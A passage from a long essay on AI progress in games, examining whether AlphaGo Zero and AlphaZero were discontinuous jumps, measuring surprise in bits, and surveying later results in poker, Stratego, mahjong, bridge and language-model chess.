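Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the Go graph dated from 2014. The second answer is strong because Yamashita had extended the same kind of trend in 2011 and Grace had published the rate of about a stone a year in 2013, so nobody invented the measure to make AlphaGo look ordinary. The switch to Elo also raised Christiano's estimate, which weakened his own argument.

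Even with the trend fixed in advance, we still have to choose how to place AlphaGo Zero on it. People measured the early programs largely by the handicaps they needed against humans. They measured AlphaGo Zero by its results against other programs, because no human was strong enough to give it a useful game. Christiano's conversion between the two measures assumes that one stone is still worth 230 points far above the level of the best humans.

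The handicap match of July 2026 allows a rough check measured directly in handicap stones. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, and he had thought that three stones would favour him. Suppose that AlphaGo Zero was also two or three stones stronger than the best human in 2017. If Christiano's estimate is correct, the programs of 2012 were four or five stones weaker than a top professional. Go programs then gained six to eight stones in five years, which puts AlphaGo Zero one to three years ahead of a trend of one stone a year. If its lead over the best human was actually six stones, as some analysts had expected before the match, it was five or six years ahead of the trend.

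This check probably gives too low an estimate, because KataGo had only 20 seconds per move in that match and because handicaps may stop reflecting progress near perfect play. Yudkowsky remarked that he would not have been shocked to learn that a perfect player could not give Lee nine stones. If perfect play is only a few stones above the best humans, even enormous improvements against other programs will hardly change the handicap a program can give humans.

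Elo ratings from self-play, by contrast, can overstate progress. A new version trains against its predecessors or close relatives and may learn to exploit weaknesses that other opponents don't share, so its rating rises by more than its strength against players in general. The rating formula also assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A's lead over C is the sum of the two leads. The attacker that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs is an extreme exception. If a quarter of the 1,840 points that AlphaGo Zero gained after the Fan Hui match came from exploiting such weaknesses, its lead over the trend would shrink by a little over two years.

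The two measures therefore give a range of about one to eleven years. Christiano's figure of ten years is near the top, although the slower rates in the table would extend the range upwards. By AI Impacts' definition, AlphaGo Zero might have barely qualified as a moderate discontinuity. It would be hard to call it a robust one because the earlier records are so poor and the result depends so much on the choice of scale.

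### Why chess had no such jump

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an overview of the dispute, accepts that AlphaGo "really was a discontinuous improvement on previous Go engines" but describes chess engines as having improved gradually. It says that Yudkowsky preferred the Go example and Christiano preferred the chess one, and warns that people can find a comparison to support almost any view.

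Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he expected a graph of chess strength to look like. Yudkowsky guessed that it would rise a little faster around Deep Blue, level off, and jump again with AlphaZero, but said he held no strong opinion. Christiano then posted the Swedish ratings. These can't be used to check Yudkowsky's guess about Deep Blue, because they cover programs running on ordinary computers. Christiano thought it was too early for the ratings to show the full effect of neural networks, since the last point reflected only the first version of those networks.

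AlphaZero's chess matches better indicate how much the new method added. In the larger 2018 test, it scored about 57% against Stockfish, a lead of some 50 Elo points, which is about what chess programs had been gaining each year. Nearly the same method that had put Go programs up to a decade ahead of their trend therefore added about a year's progress in chess.

Christiano attributed such jumps to low prior investment. Many programmers had worked on chess for decades and had already found most of the easy improvements. Go programs were often the work of one or two people, so a team of 15 to 20 with Google's computers could make many years of progress at once. He expected a graph of Go strength against research spending to look much smoother than a graph against time. More generally, he concluded that such jumps become rarer as a technology grows more valuable, because more people are already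 investing in improvements.

Brundage also argued that if DeepMind had built AlphaGo ten or twenty years later with the same methods, better hardware might have taken it from amateur to superhuman in one jump. Ten or twenty years earlier, the same methods would probably not have produced a superhuman program. The size of a jump thus depends partly on how long a promising approach has gone without a serious attempt, which tends to be longer in a field with few people.

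The account is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had the graph of strength against spending that would test it. Without one, anyone can say after a jump that the field must have been neglected. Allis had considered and rejected neglect as the reason Go programs lagged in 1994. Go did lack a big salaried team before DeepMind, but it is hard to know how much such a team could have done with the methods of the 1990s.

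It could help to know whether the jump also existed inside DeepMind, a question Issawiki raises. If the company tried many designs and each was slightly better than the last, outsiders saw a jump because they saw only the finished program. If one design suddenly worked far better than the next best, the technology itself jumped. The published versions give some support to gradual steps, since the program that beat Fan Hui was weaker than the one that beat Lee, and the October 2017 program beat the May 2017 one in 89 of 100 games. But they do not include the designs that DeepMind tried and dropped.

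AlphaZero improved on the best existing program by much more in shogi, where it led Elmo by about 400 points, than in chess. Programmers had started on shogi later than on chess and had probably put less work into it, which fits Christiano's explanation. However, frequent draws compress the scale in chess, and conventional search may suit shogi less well.

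## How surprising a result is once earlier results are known

Everyone who accepts the same trend will calculate the same size for a jump above it, but how much the jump surprises them depends on what they believed beforehand. For example, how surprising someone found AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi depended mostly on what they had concluded from the earlier results in Go.

### Surprise in bits

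Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome the probability p, and it then happens. The surprise, in bits, is

surprise = log₂(1/p)

An outcome with a 50% chance carries one bit of surprise. Each halving of the probability adds a bit, and an outcome that the forecaster thought certain carries none. The table converts the AlphaGo probabilities from the forecasting sites and one superforecaster into bits.

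| What happened | Forecaster | Probability beforehand | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program beat a Go professional in 2016 | Metaculus, before the Fan Hui news | 20% to 30% | 2.3 to 1.7 |
| The same | Metaculus, after the news | 90% | 0.15 |
| AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol | Good Judgment Open | 65% | 0.62 |
| The same | Metaculus | 64% | 0.64 |
| The same | One superforecaster | 5% | 4.3 |
| Lee won one of the last three games | Metaculus | 25% | 2.0 |
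| No human beat AlphaGo in 2017 | Metaculus | 99% | 0.01 |

AlphaGo's match win hardly surprised the forecasting crowds. Calibrated forecasters who say 65% should expect 0.93 bits of surprise on average, because they get 0.62 bits when the likelier outcome happens and 1.5 when it doesn't. Lee Sedol's win in a single game surprised Metaculus users about three times as much as his loss of the match.

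The number of bits also depends on how much detail the description includes. A 65% chance of winning the match implies about a 58% chance of winning each game, which gives the exact score of 4–1 a probability of 24%. The score carries 2.1 bits and the bare win only 0.62, although both describe the same match. Comparing how surprising two results are is fair only if their descriptions are equally specific.

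People inside DeepMind had reason to be less surprised than the crowds. Demis Hassabis, interviewed in Game Changer's *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI*, recalls that AlphaGo was still considerably weaker than Lee when DeepMind announced the match, but its rating was rising fast enough to overtake him in time. By March, internal tests put it ahead. They also showed that it badly misjudged certain complicated fights, which came up in about one game in five, so the team expected to win 4–1. With an 80% chance in each game, AlphaGo would win the match 94% of the time, and its win would carry only 0.09 bits of surprise. Those odds are probably too high, because DeepMind had tested AlphaGo against earlier versions of itself, and Hassabis says the team worried that it had merely learned to beat those.

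An important result can be unsurprising. David Levy's article had predicted that a chess program would beat the champion in 1997, so Deep Blue's win hardly surprised him, although it ended forty years of work. A detail can also be hard to predict without being important. Hardly anyone could have guessed that AlphaZero would win exactly 155 games and lose 6 in its thousand-game match with Stockfish, but 156 wins would have led to the same conclusion.

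How surprising a result is depends on what a person already expected, so it doesn't measure discontinuity. The Go champion lost to a computer at roughly the time the long-term trend implied, but Piet Hut had said in 1997 that this might take a hundred years. If he meant a 50% chance within a century, with the same chance every year, he was giving the next twenty years a 13% chance, and the result carried about three bits of surprise for him. Someone who has watched a program train can also be unsurprised by a large jump.

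### When several games share a method

Bits are convenient for a series of results because they add up. For three results A, B and C,

total surprise = log₂(1/P(A)) + log₂(1/P(B given A)) + log₂(1/P(C given A and B))

Suppose programs have a 20% chance of becoming superhuman at each of three games within some period. If the games are independent, success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others. Each success then amounts to 2.3 bits of surprise, and all three together amount to 7.0 bits.

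Now suppose instead that someone may have found a method that suits all three games. The chance that the method works is 0.2. If it works, each game falls to it with probability 0.9, and if not, each falls with probability 0.025 for some other reason. Game A still has the same chance as before:

P(A) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.20

Once A has fallen, the method probably works:

P(method works given A) = (0.2 × 0.9) / 0.20 = 0.90

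This raises the chance for B:

P(B given A) = 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.025 = 0.81

Once the method has also succeeded at B, it almost certainly works, and it has a 90% chance of succeeding at C. The successes at A, B and C carry 2.3, 0.3 and 0.2 bits of information, so most of the surprise is in the first. After the success at A, a failure at B would have been the surprising result, at 2.4 bits.

Early failure is informative as well. If a serious attempt at A fails, the chance for B drops from 20% to about 5%.

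The link between the games does not need to be so strong. In the last row of the table, the probability of a superhuman result in each game is 0.5 if the method works and 0.125 if it doesn't. The starting chance is again 20%.

| Link between the games | A | B | C | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Strong | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Weak | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

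A forecaster has to judge how strongly earlier results bear on later ones before the later ones come in. Deep Blue's win at chess in 1997 was weak evidence about Go, because nobody had a good formula for scoring Go positions. Hassabis says that he and David Silver could already see at the time that the chess method would not carry over. After AlphaGo Zero, forecasters had to judge whether its method would carry over from Go to chess.

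### Whether the Go method would work in chess

Yudkowsky posted his essay on AlphaGo Zero to LessWrong, a discussion site, on 21 October 2017. In the comments, the user Zvi asked which other games the same method would master, and thought it should work in chess "with almost no modifications".

Zvi pointed to similarities between Go and chess. Go has a fixed set of possible moves, so the network can score each one. It has no hidden information and no dice, the winner is always clear, and players hardly need to know how a position came about. All of this is nearly as true of chess. Zvi would not have been shocked if such a program crushed the best chess engines, and expected the opening to be the real test, because centuries of human study might still help there.

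Another user, gjm, doubted it for four reasons:

- The networks in AlphaGo look for local patterns, which suits a Go board because it is large compared with the patterns that matter. A chess board is tiny.
- Judging a Go position is difficult and slow however one does it. In chess, counting material takes almost no time and gives much of the answer, and tactics usually decide the game. Looking at more positions should therefore be worth more than judging each one better.
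- A Go program can discard most moves without much risk. In chess, almost any legal move might turn out to be the best.
- Giraffe, the most successful neural chess program gjm knew of, was much weaker on an ordinary computer than programs that searched faster.

The commenter gjm suspected that chess programs might do best with no neural network at all, and that Stockfish would probably outsearch a program like AlphaGo on equal hardware. gjm called this the conventional wisdom and admitted to being no expert in chess or Go. Zvi replied that Go was more tactical than gjm supposed and that its moves were harder to narrow down, so success in Go was a good sign for chess.

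Neither Zvi nor gjm gave a probability. In terms of the example above, Zvi thought the link between the games was strong and gjm thought it was weak.

Earlier results supported gjm's view. Silver and colleagues list half a dozen earlier attempts to make chess programs learn their own evaluation. KnightCap reached the level of a human master, Giraffe that of an international master, and DeepChess that of a strong grandmaster, but programs with fast hand-written evaluations were still better. However, the learning programs all used alpha-beta search, so their results were weaker evidence about how well a network could guide a Monte Carlo search. That combination had already improved on the best programs in Hex.

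Specialists shared gjm's doubts. On 21 November, developers of both finalists in the main computer chess championship discussed the future in Chessdom's *Interview with Robert Houdart, Mark Lefler and GM Larry Kaufman* (2017). Houdart, who wrote Houdini, expected an AlphaGo-style chess program within five years if a giant company took an interest. Kaufman, of the Komodo team, said that nobody had a self-taught program that could compete with theirs, and added, "That's a fantasy." He also said that perhaps Google should take up the challenge.

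### AlphaZero's answer

The AlphaZero paper came out two weeks after that interview. The table gives the figures from its first version. Scores are out of 100 games.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Score | 28–0, 72 draws | 90–8, 2 draws | 60–40 |
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
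| Positions a second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 40,000 | Not given |
| Positions a second, opponent | 70 million | 35 million | Not given |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. In Go, it took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. These short training times still involved a lot of computation, because 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) were generating the games. Nine hours on that many chips is equivalent to about five years on one.

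*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), the journal version of December 2018, gives much longer training times for Go than the earlier version, with 30 hours to pass the Lee version of AlphaGo and 13 days in total. The times for chess and shogi hardly changed.

These results answer most of gjm's points. The same type of network worked on the small board. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions, so better judgement could make up for less search, and its network could evidently pick out the moves worth examining. As for Zvi's question about openings, AlphaZero found the twelve most common human openings by itself, played them often during training, and beat Stockfish in matches that began from each of them.

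The point about equal hardware is harder to settle. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. After the paper appeared, gjm estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power, or a little over twelve doublings. If each doubling added 20 Elo points to Stockfish's rating, that much extra power would add about 240 points, enough to score 80% against the original version. AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish. By this estimate, a faster Stockfish might have done just as well, and the best engine for a given amount of hardware could still be one with no neural network.

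Twenty points per doubling is probably too many. In the halving experiment with Stockfish 8, the last doubling added about 14 points, and Stockfish was searching far fewer positions per move than in this match. Lefler, Komodo's programmer, told Chessdom that going from 16 to 32 processors gave Komodo 15 to 20 points and Stockfish less. But gjm's argument would hold even at eight points per doubling, because AlphaZero's lead was about 100 points.

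The weaker part of the estimate is the factor of 5,000, which assumes that an operation is equally useful on either kind of chip. Stockfish's code cannot run on TPUs. Silver and colleagues describe each TPU as about as fast at running a network as a Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy. They also report that AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and won 46% of games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's. Even by gjm's count, AlphaZero had only about fifty times Elmo's processing power per move in those Elmo games, and still played it nearly even. Networks later proved useful in Stockfish too, and its developers added a small one in 2020.

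Regan's *Truth From Zero?* (2017) collects chess players' other complaints about the match. Stockfish got one minute for every move, whether the move was obvious or critical. It reportedly played without its usual opening book and endgame tables, and it had too little memory for the number of threads it ran. DeepMind had published only ten of the hundred games, all wins for AlphaZero. Regan observed that Stockfish still drew nearly three quarters of the games despite these handicaps.

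The 2018 tests dealt with many of these complaints. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in the computer championship. In further matches, AlphaZero beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. Its lead in the main match was about half as large as in 2017, so the earlier conditions may well have exaggerated its advantage, but they did not determine who won.

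### What was new in December 2017

By then, programs had been superhuman at chess for at least eleven years and at shogi for about two, so superhuman play at either game was unsurprising. The new result was that one method, with nearly the same settings throughout, had learned all three games through self-play.

The number of bits this result carried depends on how likely DeepMind was to try chess and how likely the method was to work. In *AlphaZero paper discussion (Mastering Go, Chess, and Shogi)*, a Go forum thread (pookpooi, 2017), a user who had heard Hassabis speak got the impression that he considered chess basically solved. But ChessBase's *Alpha Zero comparing orang utans and apples* says his turn to chess was no surprise, because he had been a strong junior chess player. Suppose someone in October had given DeepMind a 50% chance of trying chess and a 60% chance of succeeding if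 it tried. The result would then have had a probability of 30% and carried 1.7 bits, with one bit from DeepMind's decision to try chess and 0.7 from the method's success.

The shogi result should have been only a small surprise once the chess result was known. Most of the reasons for doubting that a superhuman result was possible in chess apply to shogi too, since its pieces also move in different ways from one another and can act at a distance. But both results came out in the same paper, so nobody had a chance to forecast the shogi result after seeing the chess one.

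The timing made the paper seem more surprising than it was. Houdart had forecast that the result might come within five years, and it came in the first two weeks. If he meant a 50% chance over the five years, with the same chance every day, the probability of that was about 0.5%, or 7.6 bits of surprise. But any other two weeks in the five years were about as unlikely. On the same assumption, a result at any time within the five years carried one bit of surprise.

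### MuZero

AlphaZero's search still needed the rules to work out which position would follow each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, November 2019) introduced MuZero, which instead has to learn what its moves lead to.

It uses three trained functions. One, h, turns what the program has observed so far into a list of numbers, s⁰. Another, g, takes such a list and a possible move a, and produces the next list along with a predicted reward r. The third, f, reads off move probabilities **p** and an expected result v:

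s⁰ = h(observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

**p**ᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The search applies g repeatedly, so it moves through imagined positions without consulting the rules. Training only optimizes the lists of numbers for predicting moves, results and rewards up to five steps ahead, so they don't have to describe a real board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go, the learned model also still worked well when Schrittwieser and colleagues had the program search for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training.

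To someone who knew about AlphaZero, another superhuman chess program was unsurprising, though it was unclear how much strength MuZero would lose without being given the rules. There was more reason to doubt that it would do well in Atari video games, where it had to work from the picture on the screen. Earlier programs that planned with a learned model had done much worse there than programs that did not plan. MuZero beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 games, but its median score was only slightly higher, at about 20 times that of human testers compared with 19 times for the earlier program.

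In the shared-method example, success at A made success at B and C likely because all three were known to be the same kind of game. Atari was outside the group that Zvi had described, so success there is better evidence of how widely the method applies than success at another board game could be. However, Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

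### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Two people can agree on every fact about a result and still disagree about what it shows, because each has a different model of what was likely. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had argued for years over whether a single AI project could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson expected many organisations to advance together. In October 2017, Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side. His argument has five premises:

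1. On Hanson's view, the basic design of an AI system matters less than accumulated knowledge of each field and special components that many companies supply.
2. AlphaGo Zero discarded everything people had learned about Go over the centuries. Its design was also simpler than that of earlier versions, and it played better.
3. On Hanson's view, one laboratory should not get far ahead of the rest. DeepMind did, thanks to its own chips or its own expertise.
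4. Go programs went from losing to professionals to being far out of human reach in two years, without any program improving its own design.
5. AlphaGo Zero lacks whatever makes people good at so many things. If progress were going to be slow and piecemeal even for systems that have this ability, a system without it should not have advanced so fast.

Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one small system could beat the whole world at a range of tasks as wide as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that outdo people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and that the main difficulty is managing the complications. Finding another tool was therefore weak evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough.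 Better evidence would be the complexity of systems that can do many things, such as the human brain, which appeared to be complex.

A likelihood ratio makes the disagreement exact. Let E be the AlphaGo Zero result, and let Y and H stand for the two men's views. Then

odds of Y over H afterwards = odds beforehand × P(E given Y) / P(E given H)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is how many bits more surprising E is on Hanson's view, H, than on Y. If Y gives E a 20% chance and H gives it 5%, the ratio is 4, and E is two bits more surprising on H.

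Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson gave a figure for the likelihood ratio. Any ratio above 1 would mean that AlphaGo Zero favours Yudkowsky's view, but he also wrote that the debate could "start to settle", which requires a higher ratio. A reader who began at even odds would need a ratio of 4 to become 80% confident in his view, and 9 to reach 90%. Hanson's position requires a ratio close to 1. At 1.2, the same reader would move from 50% to about 55%.

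Yudkowsky's view cannot have made the result very likely, because he had not expected AlphaGo's success either. To get a ratio of 4, he therefore has to show that Hanson's view made the result very unlikely. Premises 1 and 3 are supposed to show this, but both apply a claim about broad systems to a single game. Hanson can consistently say that simple tools often solve small, well-defined problems. Premise 3 is also weak because volunteers and small teams soon built strong programs on the same lines, including KataGo. Hassabis explains that following is much easier than innovating because a follower already knows that the thing can be done.

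Hanson compared the result to a terrorist attack. A big attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but each day without one is slight evidence that they are not, and over the whole record the two may cancel. For example, suppose Yudkowsky's view gives each year a 20% chance of a tool as impressive as AlphaGo Zero, and Hanson's gives it 10%. A year with such a tool then favors Yudkowsky's view by a ratio of 2 to 1, and a year without one favors Hanson's by 0.9 to 0.8, so it takes about six years without such a tool to cancel one year with it.

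AlphaZero was a better test of the argument than AlphaGo Zero because it showed that the same tool worked in more than one game, which counts somewhat in Yudkowsky's favour. In chess, however, Stockfish drew on decades of human knowledge and was only 50 to 100 points behind, roughly as someone who values such knowledge would expect. Three board games with complete information are also a very small part of the range Hanson was talking about. A ratio of a little more than 1 seems fair for the whole series of results, and a much larger one would need evidence from outside games.

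### Hindsight and unreported failures

The link between Go, chess and shogi is easy to see now that one method has mastered all three. In October 2017 a forecaster had to decide whether to group chess with Go, and gjm gave four sensible reasons not to. Anyone who now puts the chance of success in chess at 81%, as in the example, is partly relying on knowing that the method succeeded.

Even Hassabis, who knew more about AlphaGo than any outsider, says that progress looks smooth in retrospect but that the outcome of every step was uncertain at the time. Aja Huang, AlphaGo's lead programmer, thought Hassabis had lost his mind when he suggested, a few months into the project, that the team should aim to play a 9 dan professional one day.

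People can also remember a result as more surprising than it was. Yudkowsky recalled that forecasters gave AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee, which would make its win a surprise of 2.3 bits, but the crowds' forecasts made it only 0.6 bits. The only way to avoid such errors is to use probabilities that people wrote down beforehand. For chess after AlphaGo Zero, there seem to be none, only remarks such as Zvi's that success "wouldn't shock me".

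Zvi raised the other objection in the same exchange: laboratories do not report what fails, so there might be many games on which the method had not worked. Suppose that a laboratory tries up to ten games in turn, stops at the first success and publishes only that. Using the numbers from the strong link above, a working method is almost certain to produce a success somewhere. Without one, the laboratory still has a 22% chance of finding something to publish:

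1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22

The likelihood ratio in favour of a shared method is then 1/0.22, or about 4.5. For a game named in advance, it would be 0.9/0.025, or 36. A reader who allows for the hidden attempts should be 53% confident in the method instead of 90%, and give the next game a 49% chance instead of 81%.

For Go, this correction should be small. People had named it as the next great challenge long before DeepMind began, so it can't have been picked afterwards from a list of ten. Chess was just as obvious a next step. In October, only weeks before the chess results came out, DeepMind's silence about chess might have meant that an attempt had failed, and the same Go forum user who had heard Hassabis speak suspected him of avoiding a comparison with Stockfish.

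The objection is stronger against the claim that the method works for many games, because DeepMind chose which games to report. It left out Chinese chess, for example, although pookpooi guessed that it did so for diplomatic reasons. Failed training runs are less of a worry, because Silver and colleagues say that AlphaZero performed about equally well every time they trained it. They also report, in the first version of their paper, that several ways of encoding the board and the moves worked.

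## Games with hidden information, and language models that play chess

Chess, shogi and Go are similar games, so AlphaZero's success in all three is only weak evidence of how well its method would work in other kinds of games. Later results include poker and Stratego, which are a different type of game because players hide information from each other. Language models, which are programs trained mainly to continue text, have also played chess, using a different method from AlphaZero's.

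### Why ordinary search is not enough

Suppose Alice and Bob have each put one chip into a pot. Alice draws a card that only she sees, which is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser. She may then bet two more chips. If she does, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching her bet. If he calls, or if she doesn't bet, the card determines who wins the pot.

When Alice bets, Bob can risk two chips to win four. If she bets only with winning cards, he loses two chips by calling. If she bets with every card, half of her bets are bluffs, and calling earns him ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1 chip on average. The value of his position therefore depends on what Alice would have done with the card she doesn't hold. AlphaZero's network gives each position a single value, but Bob's position has no single value until Alice's whole strategy is fixed.

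Alice also has to vary her play, whereas a chess player who knows the best move can play it every time. Before subtracting the chip she has already paid, Alice averages one chip per deal if she never bluffs, because Bob learns to fold whenever she bets. She also averages one if she always bluffs, because he learns to call. If she bluffs with a random half of her losing cards, she averages 1.5 chips whatever Bob does.

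Self-play can also fail. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only to beat its latest version switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the program doesn't improve. Programmers therefore aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often cannot lose on average. But they may win less from a weak opponent than someone who exploits the opponent's mistakes.

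### Poker

The main route to an equilibrium in poker has been regret minimisation. After each practice round, the program works out what every available action would have earned and compares that with what it did earn. The regret for action a after T rounds is

R_T(a) = the sum, over rounds t = 1 to T, of u_t(a) − u_t

where u_t(a) is what a would have earned in round t and u_t is what the program earned. In the next round, the program picks actions in proportion to their regrets, ignoring the negative ones. If it loses a point by playing scissors against rock, its regret is 2 for paper (a win instead of a loss), 1 for rock and 0 for scissors, so it next plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. Its choices keep shifting, but when two such programs play each other, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. In poker, the calculation runs separately at every decision point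 and takes account of how likely the other player and the cards are to lead there.

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, used this method to compute a rough strategy for the whole game, then refined it during play. Brown and Sandholm (2018) explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that a chess program can solve the rest of a game in isolation, but Libratus has to keep its new solution for the rest of a hand consistent with its strategy for the whole game. Otherwise, an opponent could profit by steering play towards situations where the two differ.

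In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading specialists over 20 days. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), or about 17,600 over the match. Luck alone would produce such a result between equal players about once in 5,000 matches.

Pluribus extended the approach to six players in 2019. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, and *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) says such games pose fundamental additional problems. In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13, according to Carnegie Mellon University, or 15, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. In a separate test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played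 5,000 hands against five copies of the program.

Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds per hand in the main test, after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 0.025. A program no better than its opponents would do that well about 3% of the time, so this is much weaker statistical evidence than Libratus's match.

Libratus won at poker eleven months before the AlphaZero paper appeared, so AlphaZero could not have helped anyone predict it. Forecasters who thought hidden cards would keep human poker players ahead long after programs had won at Go chose dates that were too late. Anyone who expected AlphaGo's method to spread to poker would have been roughly right about the date but wrong about the method. Michael Bowling's team had essentially solved the two-player game with fixed bet sizes in 2015, which was a better clue. Libratus was the best guide to Pluribus. The researchers surveyed in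 2016 gave dates for poker that were about right, though they knew of neither program.

### Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until the piece meets an enemy piece. Popular Science's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* gives 10⁵³⁵ possible states for the game, compared with 10¹⁶⁴ for no-limit poker. For a programmer, though, the amount of hidden information matters more than the number of states.

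In Texas hold'em a player can have only 1,326 two-card hands, so a poker program can keep a separate value for each. A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, and listing them at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ years. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) say that the techniques that worked in poker could not handle Stratego because of this growth in computation.

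DeepMind's program DeepNash avoided the problem by not using search. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it by self-play with a method that stops the circling seen in rock-paper-scissors. They changed the payoffs so that a player loses points for straying far from a reference strategy, which makes training settle on a strategy. That strategy becomes the new reference, and training starts again. After enough rounds, the strategies approach an equilibrium of the original game.

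DeepNash won 84% of its online games against people, according to Gizmodo, and Google DeepMind (2022) reports that the program ranked in the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest Stratego site. That is expert play, but a ranking against whoever is online does not show that a program can beat the champion. Sokota and colleagues judge that people were still ahead.

In 2025, the Stratego program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and more than a dozen Dutch ones, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss in 20 games over three weeks. Counting draws as half, that is a score of 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 matches. Niemeijer had time to study the program between games and knew that it would not adapt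 to him. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against visitors.

Ataraxos also brought search back, in a form suited to hidden pieces:

1. A belief network, trained on self-play games in which the true arrangement is known, proposes likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
2. The program plays out its candidate moves under each of these arrangements and estimates how good each move is.
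3. It treats the estimates as a little extra training for the current decision, adjusts its move probabilities accordingly, and draws a move from them.

Sokota and colleagues linked the size of each training update to the strength of the pull towards a reference strategy. Both start large to speed up early progress, then shrink so that the pull does not distort the final strategy.

Anyone who grouped Stratego with chess and Go after AlphaZero would have expected this result much too early, since it took more than seven years. DeepNash could have misled them again, because AlphaGo went from beating a 2 dan professional to beating Lee Sedol in five months, whereas Stratego programs took about three years to go from expert level to beating the champion. They were held back by the lack of a method rather than a lack of money, since Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train and the earlier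 industrial effort had cost millions. It was hard to predict when someone would find that method from either computing power or the size of the game.

The method soon spread to other games. Sokota and colleagues used it to beat three champions at Barrage, a Stratego variant with eight pieces a side, over 200 games. They also set new records for programs in the cooperative card game Hanabi and beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game that pits one player against two. The Barrage result should have surprised few people who knew about the Niemeijer match. The Hanabi and *dou dizhu* results are better evidence that the method works across different kinds of games, though neither tested it against the best human players.

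Not every game with hidden information needs such special treatment. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a real-time game of conquest on a partly hidden map. They used plain self-play, rewarded only wins, and needed seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Hidden information alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a game needs special treatment. The amount of hidden information and how heavily good play depends on bluffing probably matter more.

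### Mahjong and bridge

Mahjong and bridge have no result as clear as the one in Stratego. In 2019 Microsoft's mahjong program Suphx reached 10 dan on Tenhou, a Japanese online site where very few people have ever held that rank. Like DeepNash's ranking, this is evidence of elite play over many games, but not of victory in a match against named champions. Luck in the draw means a strong player can easily lose a single session, so it takes many games to measure skill. Suphx learned from records of human games and then from self-play, so a forecaster who knew about AlphaGo could reasonably have expected something like it by then.

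Bridge took longer, and the best-known result covers only part of the game. In March 2022 NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, did better than eight world champions in 67 of 80 sets of deals. Each champion and the program played the same hands against the same computer opponents. The contest left out the bidding, in which partners tell each other about their cards through a limited set of calls that the opponents also hear. To bid well, a program must also understand its partner's calls, a problem that doesn't arise in chess or Go.

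Both expert forecasts of fifteen games predicted that bridge programs would play at grandmaster level, the first in 2000 and the second in 2010. Neither forecast covered poker, mahjong or Stratego. Allis had thought Go and bridge programs faced the same obstacle, which was that they could not gain experience. Once Go programs could, shogi and chess followed within a year or two, but bridge did not.

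### Chess from text alone

Ordinary computers had been able to beat any human at chess for well over a decade by the time people started playing against language models, but that helped the models very little. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, from training text that includes many chess games and books. It does not run a tree search unless someone connects it to one, and it has to keep track of the board as it writes.

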